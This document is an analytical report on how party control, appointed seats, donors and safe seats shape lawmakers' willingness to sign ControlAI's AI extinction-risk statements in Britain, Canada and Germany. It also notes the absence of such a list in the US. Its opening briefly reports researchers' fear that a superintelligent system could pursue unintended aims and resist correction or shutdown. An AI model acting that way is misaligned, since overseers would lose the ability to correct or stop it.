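# How political institutions shape lawmakers' willingness to sign AI extinction-risk statements

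## What are lawmakers asked to sign, and how many have signed?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Several leading AI companies say they intend to build it. Some prominent researchers fear that if such a system pursued aims its makers had not intended, people might be unable to correct it or shut it down, and in the worst case humanity would not survive. Other researchers think this is unlikely, or too remote to guide policy.

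Since late 2024, campaigners have asked lawmakers to take a public position, usually by signing their names to an extinction-risk statement. This is a short text about the possibility that AI could cause human extinction, and it usually ends with a request for regulation or prohibition. By mid-2026, more than 125 lawmakers had signed in Britain, 33 in Canada and one in Germany. Members of the US Congress had no comparable list to join.

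Political institutions might explain much of this. Parties differ in how tightly they control their members, some chambers are elected and others appointed, and campaign money and unsafe seats affect legislators more in some systems than in others. But this may also reflect where campaigners have spent their time and what exactly they asked people to sign. Telling these explanations apart requires a close look at the statements and the lists of signatories.

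### ControlAI and its method

One non-profit, ControlAI, is responsible for the British, Canadian and German statements. It is a company limited by guarantee in the UK and a 501(c)(4) organisation in the United States, a tax status open to non-profits that lobby. ControlAI wants a worldwide prohibition on developing superintelligence, but on its American page it declines to support moratoriums on AI data centres because it believes they do nothing about extinction risk.

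ControlAI's staff write to lawmakers they have never met, ask for a meeting, explain the risk and then ask the lawmaker to support the statement publicly. They later ask those who sign to speak out under their own name, and eventually to act in parliament. The fullest account of how this has gone in Britain is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post by lgonza on the Effective Altruism Forum. The account is not independent, because lgonza and a co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft. They declare this conflict of interest.

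*What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (2026), by ControlAI's lead on the UK Parliament, explains why the group asks lawmakers for a signature after briefing them. Anyone can verify a public stance, so a signature lets other members know that a colleague understands the issue and cares about it. ControlAI is betting that concern will then spread through Parliament's own networks faster than a handful of staff could spread it.

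When ControlAI first showed its wording to a number of MPs and staffers, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and by February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. The prediction was wrong, at least for a text that uses the word as carefully as the British one does.

About half of the British lawmakers who receive a briefing go on to sign, according to ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026). lgonza gives 48.5%, excluding politicians who already supported the campaign before the meeting and those who signed without one. By early May 2026, ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings and had 125 signatures. If all of those meetings had been with lawmakers who had not yet signed, a 48.5% rate would yield about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so would have come by email or from people who had made up their minds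 before the meeting. lgonza credits only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. Half is a high rate, but it covers only lawmakers who agreed to a meeting and excludes those who never answered the email.

The campaign's exact start date is uncertain. The briefing lead says the first meetings took place in September 2024, ControlAI says its systematic briefings began in November, and lgonza says the first cold outreach was in December.

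### The British, Canadian and German texts

The UK version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has four sentences. The Canadian version has six and is considerably tougher. On 27 April 2026, the German version was the Canadian text with one word changed.

| | United Kingdom | Canada | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies "have stated" that reducing the risk should be a global priority | The same groups "have warned" of an extinction risk on a par with nuclear war; companies are building superintelligence regardless | As in Canada |
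| Definition of superintelligence | None | Systems that can compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight and upend international stability | As in Canada |
| Other kinds of AI | Specialised systems boost growth, innovation and public services | "Many AI systems are benign" | As in Canada |
| The signatory's own judgement | Superintelligence "would compromise national and global security" | Protecting Canadians from its development, at home and abroad, "must be a national security priority" | The same, with "Germans" for "Canadians" |
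| Request | The UK should deliver on its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" | Canada should negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligent AI | The same sentence, still about Canada |

In both the British and the Canadian texts, the extinction clause reports what other people have said. British signatories affirm that certain experts and executives have called for the risk to be a global priority. That is a matter of public record, so someone who thought the experts were exaggerating could still honestly sign the sentence. The claim British signatories make in their own voice, that superintelligence would compromise security, is milder and vaguer. This probably helps explain why the early warnings about the word "extinction" proved wrong.

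Canadian signatories have less room to distance themselves from the extinction warning. Their statement also attributes the warning to others, but it then treats the warning as a reason for action and complains that companies have carried on despite it. Most definitions of superintelligence describe a level of ability and leave open whether that ability is dangerous. The Canadian statement includes the danger in its definition, so anyone who accepts the opening sentence has already conceded the main point.

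The largest difference is in the request. "Binding regulation" could mean almost anything from a reporting duty to a ban, and the governing party had already promised it. In a 2025 LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, a Labour parliamentarian quoted the party's manifesto pledge of binding regulation on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and complained that the government had yet to introduce a bill. The statement's last sentence is close to a paraphrase of that pledge. A Labour member can therefore sign to ask the government to keep its word, and an opposition member to point out that it has not, without either having to defend a new policy.

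The Canadian request, which has no such basis, is for prohibition by international agreement. Canada can seek such an agreement but cannot bring it about alone. The difference between the two requests seems to come more from when the campaigns began than from a judgement about the two countries. ControlAI's briefing lead describes the British statement as a way to raise awareness and build a coalition, after which conversations with members could move on to prohibition. The Canadian campaign began later and started with prohibition. Miotti says a member of the coalition submitted an amendment to a British cybersecurity bill in 2026, and it uses the Canadian definition of superintelligence word for word. ControlAI's British supporters have therefore since seen the stronger language too, though not in the statement they signed.

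### What a signature commits a member to

Signing formally requires almost nothing of a lawmaker. To join the British list, an MP or peer sends ControlAI a short email, and ControlAI adds the member's name and photograph to its site. The member does not promise a vote or sponsor a bill. Political scientists call this position-taking, which means declaring a view in public without changing the law.

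lgonza nevertheless rates the commitment "high", the same rating as for Zero Hour, a British campaign that asks parliamentarians to back a particular climate bill. That looks too generous. lgonza's own example of a high commitment is publicly backing specific legislation, and the British statement names none. The better argument for a high rating is novelty. By lgonza's account only one sitting legislator anywhere had signed an extinction-risk statement before the campaign began, so the first British signatories had little company and no way of knowing how colleagues or newspapers would react. A member who joined as number 110 took a smaller step than the member who joined as number 3, although both signed the same words.

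The statement is short enough that people with quite different programmes can support it. The Labour writer in LabourList supports it and wants a law that makes the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who has taken a leading part in the campaign, described success to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, as serious investment in British AI capabilities, formal recognition of superintelligent AI as a security threat, and guardrails. Neither view should be treated as typical. ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, can obscure these differences because it places the total of more than 125 British supporters below a call to prohibit superintelligence, although the word "prohibit" does not appear in what they signed.

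A letter sent in September 2026 gives a rough idea of how many lawmakers would go further. On 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbencher (a member who is neither in government nor an opposition spokesperson) to make a brief case for a new law. ControlAI drafted the bill, and bills of this kind very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and pursue an international agreement. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

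The statement had 93 signatories at Westminster in May, and more than 70 people signed the letter. That is a surprisingly small drop for a request that was much more specific and put Labour members at odds with their own government. The two groups only partly overlap. John McDonnell, Zac Goldsmith, Arlene Foster and Robin Butler signed both, but the broadcaster and peer Floella Benjamin signed the letter without having been on the May list. The letter therefore suggests that many of the statement's supporters held stronger views than the statement expressed, but it does not show that three-quarters of them favour a ban.

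Fewer members have taken steps that require their own time. lgonza counts 11 MPs as co-sponsors of the March 2026 amendment, which Sobel drafted with ControlAI's input. It would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP and early signatory, obtained a debate in the Commons chamber for 19 November 2026. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described it as the first there on the subject. The statement did not oblige Lake or Sobel to do any of this, and most signatories have done much less.

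### Open letters that legislators join as individuals

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) used the format before ControlAI did. It is a single sentence placing the risk of extinction from AI among global priorities, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center, an American non-profit, wrote it for AI experts and public figures, to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks. Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, signed it, and he is the only legislator in lgonza's account. The British statement's opening sentence borrows almost directly from the center's. The Canadian text's comparison with nuclear war seems to come from the same source but goes further, because the original lists both dangers as priorities without saying they are equally grave.

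The second well-known letter is the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that it launched on 22 October 2025. Signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Because of those conditions, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, described it as neither a ban nor a moratorium in the usual sense. Extinction is mentioned only in an introductory paragraph outside the statement itself, at the end of a list of concerns that begins with people's economic obsolescence. On a strict reading, the letter is a statement about prohibition rather than extinction risk, and a legislator could sign it out of worry about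 jobs.

Very few sitting legislators can be identified among the supporters of the Future of Life Institute's statement. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), highlights a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, a former Irish president and a former US national security adviser, but nobody then serving in a legislature. One British parliamentarian very probably signed. In December 2025, the Labour politician wrote in LabourList that they had recently joined AI experts, policymakers and public figures in an open letter for an international prohibition. The article does not name the letter, but the description fits the institute's statement, launched two months earlier. Any other serving legislators who signed did so alongside a great many members of the public. The statement's own site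 has shown 71,390 signatures, and a listing by the institute has shown 134,015.

Legislators in continental Europe have signed at least one similar letter. In September 2025, Euronews (2025) reported that two members of the European Parliament, the Italian socialist Brando Benifei and the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky, had signed a call for governments to agree by 2026 on "red lines" for uses of AI too harmful to permit. The letter's list, *Individual Signatories*, also includes Michael McNamara of the European Parliament and Jan Riise of the Swedish parliament. The letter concerns dangerous uses of AI in general, so these do not count as extinction-risk signatures, but they make it hard to argue that European legislators simply avoid signing statements about AI.

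Signature counts for these letters are not directly comparable with those for ControlAI's statements. Nobody asked every member of the House of Representatives to sign the Center for AI Safety's sentence, so one signature among 435 members does not mean that the other 434 refused. National campaigns at least aim to reach a whole chamber, so it makes some sense to calculate a sign-on rate for them, meaning signatories as a share of all members on a given date.

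### The count

On 16 May 2026, ControlAI's British page listed 120 people, one of whom, the MP Kim Johnson, appeared twice. On 3 June, the Canadian page listed eight MPs and four senators individually. It also listed Martin Champoux on behalf of the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, a party that runs candidates only in Quebec. The usual Canadian total of 33 comes from counting Champoux's entry as 21 people.

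| Chamber | Date of list | Signatories | Seats | Sign-on rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK House of Commons | 16 May 2026 | 44 | 650 | 6.8% |
| UK House of Lords | 16 May 2026 | 44 | no fixed number; roughly 750–850 | 5–6% |
| Scottish Parliament | 16 May 2026 | 16 | 129 | 12.4% |
| Welsh Senedd | 16 May 2026 | 9 | 60 (before the May 2026 election) | 15.0% |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 16 May 2026 | 7 | 90 | 7.8% |
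| Canadian House of Commons, individual signatures | 3 June 2026 | 8 | 343 | 2.3% |
| Canadian House of Commons, with the Bloc | 3 June 2026 | 29 | 343 | 8.5% |
| Canadian Senate | 3 June 2026 | 4 | 105 | 3.8% |
| German Bundestag | 27 April 2026 | 1 | 630 | 0.2% |
| US Congress | no list | – | 535 | – |

The Westminster figures are slightly too low. lgonza reports 125 signatories on 5 May, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The published list has the same 32 but only 88 at Westminster. If the five missing MPs or peers were all MPs, the Commons rate would rise only to 7.5%. lgonza's own percentage is further off. He or she puts ControlAI's reach at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which implies a total of about 1,400, but the five British chambers have nearer 1,700 members, so the rate is about 7%.

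More recent totals show little change. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report*, which covers results up to January 2026, lists more than 110 British supporters. The figure reached 125 in early May, and both Ahmed at the end of July and ControlAI's home page on 21 August put it at more than 125. Recruitment may have slowed once ControlAI turned to Sobel's bill, but it is just as possible that nobody had updated a round number.

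The Scottish and Welsh rates are the highest in the table but also the least reliable. Voters in both countries elected new parliaments on 7 May 2026, nine days before the list's date, and the Senedd grew from 60 seats to 96. The 25 names therefore come from the outgoing parliaments, and some of those people may no longer hold a seat. Both chambers were also small enough for a few signatures to change the rate considerably. Three fewer would have lowered the Welsh rate from 15% to 10%. Still, it is surprising that both rates are higher than Westminster's, because on its page ControlAI invites only MPs and members of the Lords to sign.

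Canada's House of Commons has a signing rate of 2.3% if only MPs who signed individually are counted, and 8.5% if the Bloc is included. Neither way of counting is neutral. The first rate is about a third of the British rate and the second is above it, so the choice determines which House of Commons looks more willing. The eight MPs who signed individually are three Liberals, four Conservatives and one independent. ControlAI also asked more of Canadian MPs, who had to endorse an international prohibition. A Canadian rate below the British one could therefore reflect either the stronger request or greater caution among Canadian MPs.

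A more basic weakness in every row is that a member may be missing from a list because they declined after a briefing, ignored an email, or never received one. ControlAI publishes the names of those who signed and the totals of those it has briefed, but not who declined. The sign-on rate for a whole chamber therefore depends both on members' willingness to sign and on how many of them ControlAI reached. The 48.5% conversion figure comes closer to measuring willingness alone, but ControlAI has not broken it down by chamber or party, which would make it most useful for testing explanations about institutions.

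It is doubtful that ControlAI was running a signature campaign in Germany in April 2026. Its German page listed one supporter, Matthias David Mieves, a member of the Bundestag. The statement above his name said that "Canada should negotiate" a prohibition regime, and the page also invited members of the House of Lords to get in touch and mentioned a draft bill that ControlAI had presented to the British prime minister's office. An organisation seriously seeking German signatures would presumably have corrected these errors first. ControlAI had already begun briefing lawmakers in Germany, so the page was most likely an unfinished template with one early supporter. The 0.2% in the table is therefore not useful evidence about German politics.

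The blank row for the United States is even less informative, because ControlAI's American page has no statement for members of Congress to sign and no list of supporters. ControlAI nonetheless reports giving more than 100 briefings to members and their staff since mid-2025. Some members have gone further than signing a statement and proposed legislation. On 23 July 2026, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running, according to the Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*.

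## What can signing a statement cost a lawmaker, and what can it gain?

Signing takes no longer than writing a short email, so most lawmakers who don't sign must have reasons other than effort. Some do not believe that AI could cause human extinction. Others may believe it but worry about how party leaders, voters or donors would react. Political scientists have studied that worry for half a century, mostly in the US Congress and on subjects unrelated to AI.

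### Why politicians take positions

The standard account of position-taking comes from David Mayhew's *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974). Mayhew assumed that members of Congress want above all to win re-election, and concluded that they would advertise themselves, claim credit for benefits they had brought home, and take positions. Highton and Rocca (2005), in *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena*, quote his definition of position-taking as "the public enunciation of a judgmental statement" on anything that might interest political actors. They also quote his observation that politicians "often get rewarded for taking positions rather than achieving effects".

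Legislators can rarely prove that their own efforts got a law passed, but anyone can check what they said about it. According to adambrown.info's *Mayhew*, a political scientist's summary of Mayhew's book, members usually get credit for the position itself, whether or not the law passes or works, so they have little reason to care whether it is a good law. An extinction-risk statement ought to suit them well because it is short and easy to understand, and it changes no law, so nobody can later blame them for its results.

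In Mayhew's account, politicians take positions to appeal to voters, but few British voters will ever see an MP's signature on this statement. lgonza reports that ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, which is only about 15 per MP even if all of them went to the House of Commons. Party officials, colleagues and lobbyists are more likely than voters to notice a new signature.

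### Legislators with more than one principal

*Competing Principals, Political Institutions, and Party Unity in Legislative Voting* (Carey 2007) offers a way to account for those other audiences. In this literature, a principal is anyone who can reward or punish a legislator and can therefore make demands. Party leaders are principals for almost every legislator, because they control committee seats, staff and often the nomination for the next election. Political institutions determine who the other principals are. Where candidates of the same party compete with each other for votes, voters become a rival principal, and an elected president can be another. Legislators face a difficult choice only when their principals want different things.

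Donors are not a separate principal in this scheme. In an earlier working paper, *Political Institutions, Competing Principals, and Party Unity in Legislative Voting*, Carey (2005) counts access to campaign finance among the resources that party leaders may control. That makes less sense in the United States, where candidates can raise a great deal of money without their party's help. The rest of this section therefore extends Carey's idea by treating American donors as a separate principal.

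Carey tested the account on recorded votes, in 17 countries in the working paper and 19 in the published article. The working paper measures unity as the absolute difference between the shares of a party's voting members who vote aye and nay, so a party that splits 90 to 10 scores 0.8. Close votes count for more in a party's average, because unity matters most when the result is in doubt. Parties whose candidates compete with each other for votes scored 0.09 lower than comparable parties whose candidates do not. Governing parties scored 0.11 higher than opposition parties in parliamentary systems, but had no such advantage in presidential systems.

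These effects are modest. A fall of 0.09 means between four and five more members in every hundred break ranks. Carey also found large differences between parties in the same country, which national institutions cannot explain.

Party leaders probably care less about signatures than about votes, because a statement, unlike a lost vote, cannot defeat a government. Members can also avoid taking sides more easily on a statement than on a vote. Carey points out that staying away from a vote is a less visible breach of unity than voting with the other side. Declining to sign is even less visible, because outsiders can't distinguish it from never having received ControlAI's email. Nearly all the risk and credit therefore come from signing.

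### A rule for deciding whether to sign

A rough rule can combine these ideas. For each audience, take the chance that it notices the signature (N), the strength of its reaction (R) and its power over the member's career (P). Multiply the three, add up the results for all the audiences, and then add the member's own conviction (C):

Score = C + Σ (N × R × P)

The member signs if the score is above zero. N runs from 0 to 1. R runs from −10 for fury to +10 for delight, and C uses the same scale. P is each audience's share of control over the member's career, so the shares add up to 1. The numbers below are invented to show how the arithmetic works, and all four lawmakers have the same mild conviction of 0.5. The German member entered the Bundestag from a party list. The American faces a serious challenger in a primary, the vote that chooses a party's candidate.

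| | Party leaders | Voters | Donors | Conviction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British backbencher | 0.4 × −2 × 0.5 = −0.40 | 0.1 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.1 × −1 × 0.1 = −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| British minister | 1 × −9 × 0.8 = −7.20 | 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.1 × −1 × 0.1 = −0.01 | 0.50 | −6.70 |
| German list member | 0.4 × −2 × 0.8 = −0.64 | 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.1 × −1 × 0.1 = −0.01 | 0.50 | −0.14 |
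| US House member facing a primary | 0.4 × −2 × 0.1 = −0.08 | 0.1 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.5 × −5 × 0.3 = −0.75 | 0.50 | −0.27 |

Only the minister's refusal would withstand small changes to these numbers. Ministers and their parliamentary aides, known together as the payroll vote, must support government policy in public or resign. A minister who signed a call for the government to keep its promise on AI would be criticising colleagues, and the prime minister would certainly notice. On these numbers, the minister would sign only with a conviction above 7.2, which describes someone ready to leave office over the issue. The backbencher signs, but only just, and would refuse if the leaders' reaction hardened from −2 to −3. If party control matters, members of the payroll vote should be almost absent from the British list, even when backbenchers from their own party are on it.

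Appointed members have much less to fear. Suppose party leaders hold only a tenth of the power over a peer who has a seat for life, voters and donors hold a negligible share, and the peer holds the rest. The peer's score would be 0.42, about three times the backbencher's. Peers should therefore be more likely than MPs to sign after the same briefing.

The German member and the British backbencher have the same convictions and equally displeased leaders, but the German member refuses to sign because the German leaders' control of the party list gives them more power over their members. That power also makes leaders' approval count for more. If both sets of leaders mildly favoured the statement, at +2 instead of −2, the list member's score would rise to 1.14 and the backbencher's to 0.93. Strong party control should therefore produce parties in which nearly everyone signs or hardly anyone does,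 but it need not lower the total number of signatures. However, Carey's working paper gives a reason to doubt that the two countries differ much. It puts closed party lists in the same category as single-member constituencies without primaries, since neither makes candidates of the same party compete for votes.

Whether the American member signs depends on how likely donors are to notice. If they never noticed, the score would be 0.48, and the member would still sign if the chance of their noticing were below about one in three. If money deters lawmakers, members with a contested primary should speak out less than unchallenged colleagues of the same party and similar views, and the gap should be widest where the industry is spending.

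An insecure seat gives voters more of the power over a lawmaker and party leaders less. If the voters' share over the British backbencher rose from 0.4 to 0.6 and the leaders' share fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the score would rise from 0.13 to 0.31. Only 0.02 of that gain would come from the voters' approval, and the rest would come from the leaders' smaller share. If leaders dislike the statement, backbenchers in marginal seats should therefore sign somewhat more often than those in safe ones. If leaders are indifferent, holding a marginal seat should make little difference, except where constituents have been writing to their MP about AI.

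The formula makes the rule look more precise than it is. The rule treats audiences as separate, although donors have power over a member mainly because their money can influence voters. It also assumes that people's chance of noticing is unrelated to how strongly they react, although people with strong feelings are the ones who check lists. Finally, it leaves out colleagues, who matter a good deal.

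### Who signs cheap commitments, and when

The closest well-studied equivalent to signing an extinction-risk statement is cosponsoring a bill in Congress. A House bill has one sponsor and any number of cosponsors (Congressional Research Service, *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of House Bills*, 2025). Cosponsors add their names to another member's bill, which takes little time. Even so, Campbell found in *Cosponsoring Legislation in the U.S. Congress* that some members cosponsored often and others were reluctant to.

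Koger (2003), in *Position Taking and Cosponsorship in the U.S. House*, interviewed members and their staff and ran a regression on cosponsorship. Members used cosponsorship to address their constituents, as Mayhew would expect, but also the colleagues who decide which bills get a hearing. How much they cosponsored varied with their electoral circumstances, their position in the House and the size of their state. This supports the idea that institutions affect even signatures that take very little effort. Koger also found that members were slow to adapt after the House introduced cosponsorship, so some of the reluctance to sign an extinction-risk statement may come from unfamiliarity with a new kind of request.

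The order in which lawmakers sign helps show whether they are signalling to colleagues or to voters, since a member who only wanted to please voters could presumably sign at any time. In *Dynamics of Cosponsorship*, Kessler and Krehbiel (1996) found that in the House of 1993 and 1994, members with extreme views, on the left and on the right, were more likely than moderates to be among a bill's first supporters. The difference shrank later in the bill's history. They concluded that early cosponsors were mainly signalling to other legislators.

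ControlAI's experience in Britain looks similar in one respect. García Martínez, who leads the group's work with the UK Parliament, recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win because they saw more risk in taking a stance. The number then grew steadily to 40 or 50. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, and MPs found it easier to sign once people they trusted had.

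Signing seems to have become easier over time, based on a rough calculation from the campaign's own numbers. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reported that one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met by mid-May 2025 supported the statement, which would be about 24 people. A year later, the overall rate was about half. If half of 140 briefed lawmakers signed, and only 24 of the first 70 did, then about 46 of the next 70 signed, or two in three. The briefings may also have improved, or introductions may have led to friendlier lawmakers, and some people briefed early may have signed late.

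The British list grew by roughly 11 names a month between May 2025 and January 2026, but by about five a month from then until early May. This slowdown weakens García Martínez's claim that the message was spreading "faster and faster". The campaign may have been running out of lawmakers who were open to the idea.

There is better evidence that colleagues influence each other. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes briefing American state legislators on pending bills. Those who received briefings cosponsored the bills more often, and so did the legislators who shared offices with them. Under the decision rule, a colleague's signature could raise a member's conviction or soften the reaction the member expects from others, and Zelizer's result fits either possibility.

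### The cost of going back on a commitment

Signing a statement that does a lawmaker no harm at the time may do harm later, if the lawmaker wants to abandon the position. In *Commitment and Consequences*, Bernhard and Sulkin (2013) examined every House cosponsorship from 1989 to 2004 to find members who backed a bill and then opposed it on the floor. They expected such reversals to be rare, because colleagues rely on cosponsors when assembling a majority and can punish those who defect. Their results were consistent with reversals being both rare and punished.

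A member who signs a statement can still back away from it when constituents and party leaders disagree. Harden, in *Representation, Competing Principals, and Waffling on Bills in US Legislatures*, compared cosponsorship with final votes in the US House and the lower chambers of 46 states. Legislators whose constituents and party leaders wanted different things were more likely to support a bill and then change their minds. Harden expected the pattern to be strongest in majority parties, and found considerable support for the theory. The pattern may also appear in British governing parties, because their backbenchers can be asked to defend whatever ministers decide.

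Looser promises seem to bind lawmakers less. *Campaign Promises, Democratic Governance, and Environmental Policy in the U.S. Congress* reports that members routinely break their campaign promises on the environment, and are much more likely to break promises to protect it. This may be because no colleague is counting on a campaign promise. Likewise, no one in Parliament is relying on the signatories of ControlAI's statement to pass a bill, so colleagues have little reason to punish a signatory who loses interest.

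Breaking a formal written pledge can hurt a lawmaker with voters. The best-known such pledge is the Taxpayer Protection Pledge, run by the American activist Grover Norquist, whose signatories promise never to raise taxes without equal cuts elsewhere. In 2011, when Congress was deadlocked over the national debt, the political scientists Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling ran survey experiments on how voters react when a lawmaker breaks it. WBUR's *If You Take A 'Pledge,' Voters Say, Don't Take It Back* (2012) reports that respondents chose between two anonymous senators, one of whom had signed the pledge and then broken it. The senator who broke the pledge had a respectable excuse, because the new taxes came with spending cuts and went towards reducing the deficit. Even respondents who agreed with the policy called that senator dishonest and spineless. In a contest between a Republican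 who had signed and a Democrat who had not, breaking the pledge hurt the Republican unless 98% of voters wanted higher taxes.

The 98% figure comes from an experiment in which voters knew almost nothing else about the candidates. The American Prospect's *Anti-Tax Pledge Electoral Consequences* (2012) quotes the journalist Ezra Klein's objection that a popular incumbent with strong local ties might survive a broken pledge when a weaker one would not. The experiment could not test this, because it named neither the senators nor their parties.

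WBUR's commentator suggests that Susan Collins of Maine was free to vote for a minimum tax on millionaires in 2012 because she had never signed an anti-tax pledge. This is a weak example because six of the 47 Republican senators had not signed, yet Collins was the only Republican to vote for the tax. Senators who sign such a pledge also tend to dislike taxes already.

Research on other promises is consistent with the experiments on the tax pledge. In the survey experiment in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Cambridge University Press, 2026), American voters punished politicians who broke a promise even after learning that international constraints had made it hard to keep. *Asymmetric Accountability* reports two experiments, with 13,000 and 10,000 respondents, in which broken pledges often affected people's view of a government more than fulfilled ones did. Fulfilling a pledge could lose a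 government more support among its opponents than it gained among its supporters.

Some politicians refuse to sign pledges because they don't want to be bound by them. Ted Yoho, a Republican about to enter the House, declined Grover Norquist's anti-tax pledge because it "puts a handcuff on you", as he told PBS NewsHour in *Norquist Anti-Tax Pledge Plays Starring Role in Fiscal Debate*. ControlAI's British extinction-risk statement restricts members far less than a promise never to vote for a tax rise, because it doesn't commit them to any particular vote. Signing would mainly be a risk for ambitious backbenchers in the governing party, who might later have to defend, as ministers, a policy they had publicly called inadequate.

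The same research helps explain why party leaders might object to such a mild statement. If voters care more about broken promises than kept ones, the governing party has reason to avoid the subject of the government's overdue pledge of binding regulation, and the opposition has reason to raise it. Opposition members should therefore risk less by signing, whatever they think about superintelligence.

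### The reasons lawmakers gave ControlAI

García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings in Britain between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and 14 to their staff. MPs made up 42% of the sample, peers 35% and members of the devolved legislatures 22%. García Martínez's account covers lawmakers' reactions to an extinction-risk statement in more detail than any other source. But it is a campaigner's description of the campaign, written partly to encourage others to do the same work, and it contains no count of how often lawmakers gave each reason for hesitating.

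Lack of expertise is the best-supported reason for lawmakers' reluctance to sign. García Martínez estimated in 2025 that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI and mostly used chatbots for simple jobs such as help with a speech. MPs typically had three to five staff, who spent much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers had none. Lawmakers wanted to be able to explain an issue to constituents and colleagues in their own words, and were reluctant to speak about it if they could not remember the argument. In the decision rule, lack of expertise makes a hostile reaction more likely, because a member who signs and then cannot answer a journalist's question looks foolish.

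ControlAI relied on other people's authority to persuade lawmakers. García Martínez showed them the names of the scientists and company heads who signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in 2023, and some were surprised to find Bill Gates among them. A member who signs after seeing that list can defend the decision by pointing to the names, without needing technical knowledge. The list did not persuade everyone, because some lawmakers suspected that the chief executives were exaggerating how powerful AI is in order to attract investment.

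The evidence that lawmakers feared seeming alarmist is limited. It comes mainly from MPs and staffers who warned early on about the word "extinction". They were predicting what their colleagues would do, which suggests they thought the word would embarrass a politician. But García Martínez's account of the 140 briefings does not describe any lawmaker refusing to sign for that reason.

Several other objections were about whether the danger was real or whether anything could stop it. One staffer thought ChatGPT was useful only for chicken recipes, and that even those weren't very good. A parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. Others were defeatist and asked how governments could manage advanced AI when they had failed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. Another interrupted a briefing to ask what one lawmaker could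 do, since it was possible to "go home very aware and still not know what to do".

These accounts barely mention whips, who enforce the party's voting instructions, or donors to the lawmakers' own campaigns. García Martínez expected meetings with Labour and Conservative members to feel quite different, but found that they generally did not. The conversation depended more on whether a member had a background in computer science or a child working in technology, and sometimes on seniority. Taken at face value, these accounts suggest that conviction and confidence matter more than any audience.

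This account may understate institutional pressure. A briefing is private, so a member can be curious and frank without any party leader knowing, and the pressure would begin only when ControlAI asked for a public signature. Even then, few politicians would tell a campaigner that they agreed but were afraid of the whips. García Martínez notes that parliamentarians are usually too polite even to call a meeting a waste of time. ControlAI also has some interest in interpreting hesitation as confusion, because a better briefing can resolve confusion. And all of these reasons come from people who agreed to a meeting. A lawmaker who decided from the subject line that the topic could only cause trouble with the party would have had no reason to reply.

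## Which Westminster MPs sign, and what holds the others back?

If party leaders deter MPs from signing, few ministers or ambitious government backbenchers should sign, and opposition MPs and people with little left to gain from their party should be overrepresented. ControlAI's list of 16 May 2026 contains no known minister and a surprising number of Labour rebels. But it contains hardly anyone from the two largest opposition parties, which fear of party leaders does not easily explain.

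### What the rules allow

Collective responsibility binds the payroll vote. Ministers can argue in private until the government has settled a policy, but they can't argue about it in public afterwards. Their aides, MPs who serve unpaid as parliamentary private secretaries, face a further restriction. The Ministerial Code, the prime minister's rulebook, has long included an instruction that these aides not associate themselves with groups that campaign for particular policies. ControlAI is such a group, and it uses its statement to call on the government to keep a promise, so signing would be a problem even for an aide who found the wording mild.

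Backbenchers have more freedom to sign because the whips concentrate on votes. They send MPs a weekly notice of business and underline the most important votes three times. An MP who defies a three-line whip can lose the whip, or be suspended from the parliamentary party. Suspended MPs keep their seats but sit as independents, and they cannot stand for the party at the next election unless the whips take them back. The whips have no comparable system for signatures. They may speak privately to an MP who embarrasses a minister, but there is no sign that they have punished anyone for signing this statement.

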